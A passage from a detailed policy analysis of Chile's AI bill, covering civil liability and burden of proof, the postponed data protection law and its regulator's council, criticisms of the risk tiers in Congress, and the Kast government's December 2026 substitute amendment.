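A fine would not compensate the applicant, but Article 28 lets anyone harmed by the use of an AI system ask a civil court for damages, an end to the harmful conduct, measures to prevent more of it, and publication of the judgment. Article 29 sends these claims through the faster summary procedure, a choice the Supreme Court supported. Poder Judicial found it puzzling that a defendant must publish the judgment only when the judgment expressly orders it, since a court order always has to appear in the judgment.

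Neither article specifies whether the victim has to prove fault, but the government's explanation describes the action as fault-based, which is the general rule in the Civil Code. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern conclude that the victim would have to prove what the operator did, its fault, the damage and the link between them. The bill does not shift the burden of proof to the side that holds the evidence, so an applicant who suspects discrimination would have to show how the software treated thousands of other people, using records that the retailer and the Madrid company keep. This is Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern's most serious objection, and they want Congress to adjust the rules.

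Chilean law sometimes treats breaking a rule as fault in itself, if the rule was meant to prevent the harm that followed. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone is at fault for this reason. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern think breaches of the AI bill would rarely establish fault this way, because the connection between its duties and the harm is less clear. A judge would instead ask what care a reasonable operator would have taken, and the system's risk tier would influence the answer. Their argument is persuasive for their own example, the duty to disclose a chatbot, but weaker for high-risk systems. If a hospital's diagnostic software has no means of human supervision and nobody catches its error, the breach is closely connected to the injury.

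They also object that the bill protects only natural persons, so a company could not sue over a chatbot's false statements about it. The bill defines an "affected person" as a natural person or a group of them. But article 28 does not use that term and lets "the person" who suffers harm sue, which could include a company. The wording is just as vague about whether victims who never used the system can sue. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern believe such victims should be able to, and want the text to say so explicitly.

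They also criticize article 28 for making operators liable but ignoring people who put a system to harmful use, such as someone who asks an image generator for a defamatory picture. They extend the criticism to companies that buy AI for their own business, but those companies are deployers under article 3 and therefore operators, so the gap exists only for private users. A victim could still sue private users under the Civil Code, whose article 2317 makes people who commit a wrong together each liable for the whole damage. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern fear a clash between two liability regimes for the same harm, but the clash should be manageable if both regimes depend on fault, as they argue. The bill lacks a rule for dividing the cost between operator and user afterwards.

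They complain that the operator itself decides whether its system caused a serious incident. They go too far in describing this as leaving the investigation and punishment to the accused company, because article 13 is about warning victims and fixing the system, and the agency keeps its power to fine. But an operator that denied any connection to the harm could avoid warning victims, and article 24 contains no fine for doing so.

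### The agency's delayed start

When the government wrote the AI bill, Congress was still debating the law that would create the body to enforce it. That law, Law 21.719, created a new agency for the role, a choice Contreras had found was still undecided in 2020. The President proposes the members of the agency's governing council and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds vote, so a government needs support from outside its own coalition.

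The law was to apply from 1 December 2026. That February, The Standard CIO's *2026 y la proteccion de datos* (2026) welcomed an amendment that moved the council's installation to June, because companies would know their regulator months before it could fine them. Marcelo Drago, president of an association of data protection professionals and former head of the Consejo para la Transparencia, gave the deadline as May, and the deadline passed without a council in place.

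In late August the government was considering delaying the data law by a year, according to Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), and it soon proposed moving the date to 1 December 2027. Drago argued for six months at most. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he mainly blamed the state's lack of preparation and called for a new set of nominees. He said the delay rewarded companies that had done nothing and left those that had prepared paying for a system not yet backed by law.

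The Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the idea of a postponement in October. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports the government's argument that companies and public bodies needed time to adapt and the agency needed time to issue its rules. The bill also raised the number of council members from three to five. Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested phasing the law in and keeping its substantive rules in force. By the end of the month, the Senate's text had a shorter delay, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The final date is 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

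In November the Chamber approved the postponement and the early appointment of the council, leaving both ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). El Mostrador's opinion column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months made sense only if the state used them to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time.

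On 2 December President José Antonio Kast proposed Sandra Quijada, Carmen Domínguez, Leonardo Soto, Juan Francisco Galli and Roberto Godoy to Congress as council members (Zecchetto, 2026, *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso*). The Senate's constitution and economy committees will examine the nominations together before the full Senate votes. The nominees need 34 of the 50 senators' votes.

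The delay also affects the AI bill's timetable. If Congress had passed the 2024 text in 2026, its prohibitions would have applied from January 2027, and the agency meant to enforce them might still have had no council. Even with the nominees in office, the agency would spend much of 2027 preparing to supervise personal data across the economy, before it took on AI.

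## Criticisms and changes in Congress, 2024 to December 2026

The AI bill lost more than a third of its articles as it went through the Chamber of Deputies, at a time when Chile's data protection law had yet to take effect. In December 2026, President Kast's government proposed replacing the remaining text.

### The Chamber shortens the bill

By August 2024 Congress had joined the government's bill with a 2023 motion by eight deputies, according to a legislative file from Facultad de Medicina UC (2024). The deputies included a Communist, a Socialist, a Christian Democrat and two members of the populist Partido de la Gente. On 10 July the government had renewed the bill's "simple urgency", which formally gives a chamber thirty days to deal with a bill, though chambers often overrun. The bill was not on the agenda for the coming sittings.

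The committee on the future had already held long hearings on the motion. According to slides by Boric's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry (2024), it heard about a hundred experts over eight months. Centro de Políticas Públicas UC counts more than 35 participants across 2023 and 2024, perhaps because it counts organisations. The government also drew on a Senate working group of over a hundred specialists. Slides from June 2025, published by Santiago's chamber of commerce (CCS, 2025), still present this preparation, together with European, UNESCO and OECD principles, as the basis of the bill.

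By December 2025 the bill was in the Senate. The government's version had ten titles and 31 permanent articles (32 by the UC centre's count), while the version that reached the Senate had six titles and 18 articles. The government had filed amendments to its own bill five times.

In the clearest change, the Chamber removed the Technical Advisory Council. One witness had criticised the council's membership, given the role the bill assigned to it. Removing the council met that objection but also eliminated its seven seats for academics, industry and civil society, the only outsiders with a formal part in proposing which systems counted as high-risk. If the science ministry still writes the list of those systems, it can now do so without their input.

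CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) relays a Senate summary in which the bill keeps the four risk levels and the maximum fine of 20,000 UTM from 2024. The summary also mentions audits of high-risk systems. It describes the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition as very limited, but in the 2024 text the exception covered almost any crime. Either the Chamber narrowed the exception or the summary makes it sound narrower than it is.

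The fate of article 31, which would have let developers copy published works for data analysis, is less clear. The UC centre's outline of the shorter text mentions neither copyright nor civil liability, but an outline can easily omit a single article. By 2026 the copyright dispute had spread to another bill. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reports that in July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property in the government's *megarreforma*, a bill covering many subjects. There were serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in that bill.

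### A brake on innovation

Several witnesses told the Chamber's committee that the risk tiers covered too much. Amazon said the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad. ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected a heavy administrative burden and legal uncertainty. The UC centre, which collects these objections, adds that Chile has a small AI industry and fewer resources than the leading countries. It also reports a concern that the law could make it harder to use products developed abroad.

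Libertad y Desarrollo, a free-market think tank, also warned that the bill could slow innovation. Faro UDD (2025), a publication from Universidad del Desarrollo's think tank, describes the problem as how to balance technological development with fundamental principles. It cites Stanford University's count of 148 AI laws in 32 countries between 2016 and 2023. The yearly number fell from 39 to 28 at the end of that period. These figures show that Chile would not be unusual in regulating AI, but they don't measure how regulation affects investment.

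The UC centre bases that claim partly on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which he warned that uncertain and overlapping rules could shut European companies out of early AI innovation. His warning deserves weight, especially on the overlap with data protection law. But it is weak evidence about the risk tiers, because the AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply when Draghi wrote and nobody had been able to observe their costs.

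Defenders of the Chilean bill can also point out that the 2024 text was lighter than the EU law it was modeled on, since it required no certification or registration before a sale and set no specific duties for most software. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer, because a company deciding in 2024 whether to build a hiring tool could not know if the tool would be high-risk when there was no list of high-risk systems.

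The definition of an AI system also drew criticism. Danielle Zaror, of Universidad de Chile, said at a seminar on 15 July 2026 that the technical community considers the OECD's definition too broad and imprecise. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) summarise the session in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*. A broad definition does limited harm in a law with risk tiers, because most of the systems it brings in face very few duties. It also makes Chilean law easier to read alongside other countries' rules. A broad definition would matter more in a law without tiers, because its duties could apply to every system the definition covered.

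### Laws for each sector

Carlos Amunátegui and Matías Aránguiz, who teach law at Universidad Católica, and the mathematician Alejandro Jara proposed the most detailed alternative in the UC centre's paper of December 2025, after the bill had reached the Senate. They think any general law on AI is a mistake. They compare it to a framework law on electricity or mathematics, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one used in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They want Congress to amend each sector's laws where it finds gaps, and to let existing regulators supervise AI as part of their ordinary work.

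The chatbot example is a better argument against treating all AI alike than against the bill. The tiers already separate uses by possible harm, and nothing in the 2024 text would have put a shop's chatbot in the same class as a surgical tool. The criticism is more convincing for large general-purpose models, which have no single function by which to classify them. The 2024 bill had no rules for such models.

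Chile has already tried the sectoral method, with mixed results. In 2022 the consumer protection service told companies to disclose when a chatbot was answering customers and when they used dynamic pricing, and banned manipulative website designs. Zaror observed that companies had largely complied, though retailers resisted at first. A law of the same year let labour inspectors examine the algorithms of delivery and transport platforms, but Zaror knew of no inspection that had used this power. Evidently, a regulator with authority over algorithms also needs the staff and the will to examine them.

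Sectoral rules also leave gaps that someone must find and a majority must vote to close one by one. Some practices, such as collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database, belong to no obvious sector. The UC authors' foreign examples also show that sectoral regulation is not necessarily light. China has specific rules for labelling AI-generated content and national standards for the security of generative AI. Singapore relies on sectoral law and guidance. Japan passed a general law in 2025, but it sets principles and allocates responsibilities without risk tiers or prescribed risk assessments.

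The other half of the UC proposal replaces the risk categories with technical standards for how developers build models. These standards would cover tampering with the data used to develop a system, which the proposal describes as a surprising omission from the bill's prohibitions. Under the 2024 text, the duties on data governance and cybersecurity applied only to high-risk systems. But standards take years to write. The European Commission cited late standards as its reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, so a law that depended entirely on standards could stall for the same reason.

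### Protection from the state

Some critics wanted firmer protection of rights. *Radiografía normativa* (2024), a survey of Latin American AI regulation by the digital rights organisation Access Now, ends with considerations for regulation centred on human rights. It appeared in February, three months before the government's bill. In the Chamber's hearings, the Consejo para la Transparencia found the provisions on transparency and explainability insufficient, but it also feared unnecessary restrictions on systems that people already use.

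The council had evidence for its concern about transparency. It had mapped the algorithms that Chilean public bodies use and, as Zaror recounted, found that algorithms allocated some social benefits without the recipients knowing or being able to challenge the result. Public bodies then had to create ways to appeal and obtain an explanation. The council also found agencies that reported simple automation as AI, so a law limited to AI could miss some of the systems that decide who receives a benefit.

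Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara oppose the tiers, but they want strict rules for the state's own use of AI. They want the state to examine and register the systems it uses, and to obtain an audit before a system allocates any resources. People affected should receive understandable reasons for what the system predicted or recommended about them. An agency need not explain every calculation, but it should be able to identify the main factors in a decision. They argue that the state should have heavier duties than a private company because it is harder to hold responsible afterwards.

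Peru's 2025 regulation, which Gutiérrez and Hurtado describe, does a version of this while keeping the tiers. It sorts systems into three levels and requires public bodies to analyse the impact of high-risk systems, while companies may do so voluntarily. Chile could have made the same distinction between public bodies and companies within the 2024 framework. That would have addressed much of the business lobby's complaint about cost, but it would have left private hiring and credit decisions to other laws.

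The critics disagree on liability. The UC authors want victims to still have to prove fault, with exceptions in sectoral law. Zaror objects that a general reference to the Civil Code ignores existing special regimes and the case for strict liability.

The article on human oversight that Contreras wrote with Azuaje Pirela and two others dates from the same months as the UC paper. In it, they asked for more thought about how the bill's rule on human control would fit existing law, but they did not propose new wording for the Chamber or the Senate to adopt. There is therefore no specific amendment against which to judge whether the bill moved towards Contreras's position. Shortening the bill does not by itself meet their request, since a shorter rule can be just as badly connected to the data protection law.

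### The government looks elsewhere

Kast took office in March 2026. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, attended a United Nations forum on AI governance in Geneva in early July. About a week later, Zaror told the seminar that the government did not want to continue with the bill as it stood. Zaror said the government had announced a substitute amendment, but nobody yet knew its content. Enthusiasm was low across the parties, including among the senators who took office that year.

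Congress was more interested in narrower problems. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports that 128 deputies approved in general a separate bill against deepfakes. That bill recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and creators of content. Other bills dealt with children's use of social media and with impersonation by AI-generated voices and images. Zaror particularly approved of the impersonation bill because it closes a specific gap in criminal law. Such bills are easier to pass, but even together they would not have required the Santiago retailer to check its hiring software for bias.

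At the end of August Lincolao called the Boric bill "incongruous" and criticised its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. T13 reported that the government would file a complete substitute within days and was looking to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment. But the American example also includes regulation. According to the UC paper, a 2025 California law on large AI developers is expected to apply to more than half of the world's most important AI companies.

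Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, reported on 5 September that experts thought the difficulty was reducing bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Later that month, Lincolao took a delegation to NASA and the White House in Washington to learn from other countries' experience with standards and governance. Corvalán (2026), in *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, noted that the amendment was still in preparation.

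By October the government clearly wanted a more flexible text with no risk categories. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), the minister said she wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and warned that a country which only observes is a passenger. She also called the choice between innovation and safety a false one. She may be right, but that doesn't settle the argument about the tiers, because some safety duties should then be compatible with innovation. The government still had to explain which of the bill's duties did harm.

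Deslandes credits Chile with leading the February launch of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, an opinion column of 3 November, Gandolfi (2026) argued that the debate should be about which form of governance would both protect people and build this kind of national capacity. The column's title refers to the risk of regulating too late.

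Lincolao's draft also drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the President's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The draft would have given technology companies accelerated depreciation of 100%, letting them deduct the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit at once instead of over its useful life. This proposal drew objections over its effect on public finances. Even when such a rule mainly delays tax, the state loses revenue in the early years.

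### The Senate committee and the December amendment

The Senate's committee on future challenges, science and technology waited for the government's amendment. When it did not arrive, the committee approved the bill in general by the unanimous vote reported on 4 November. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, whose other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón.

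The vote is weak evidence of support for the tiers, because a senator who wanted to remove every risk category could still vote in general for a law on AI. The committee's past position is another reason not to read the vote as support for them. According to the UC authors, the committee concluded in its 2023 work that Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI and should first look for existing laws that no longer fitted. Etcheverry had presented the Senate working group of that period as one of the sources of the bill.

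The committee sent the bill to the full Senate and set 4 December as a provisional deadline for amendments. The government met the deadline with a substitute amendment, which Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe as a framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The amendment focuses heavily on the state and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said it enshrines "the freedom to innovate". The use of protected works and the tax incentives would be left for the debate. Searches found no report of a vote by the full Senate up to 7 December.

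The promise of no prior authorisation changes little, because the 2024 bill did not generally require companies to obtain permission before selling an AI system. Leaving penalties to other laws is a much larger change. Under the 2024 text, the retailer that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their faces risked a fine of up to 20,000 UTM for using a prohibited system. Under the amendment, an authority could fine it only after finding a breach of some other law. Data protection law is the obvious candidate, since the software analyses personal data, but Congress has voted to postpone the new version of that law. The right to human intervention in article 8 bis would also become more important, and so would the question of fit that Contreras and his co-authors raised.

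Like the UC proposal, the amendment relies on existing laws and concentrates on the state. However, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara also wanted Congress to change the sectoral laws where they failed to deal with AI. A framework that refers sanctions to those laws does not fill their gaps, and each gap would still need its own bill.

The senators can adopt the amendment, change it or keep the Chamber of Deputies' text. If they replace the tiers that the Chamber approved, the bill goes back to the Chamber.
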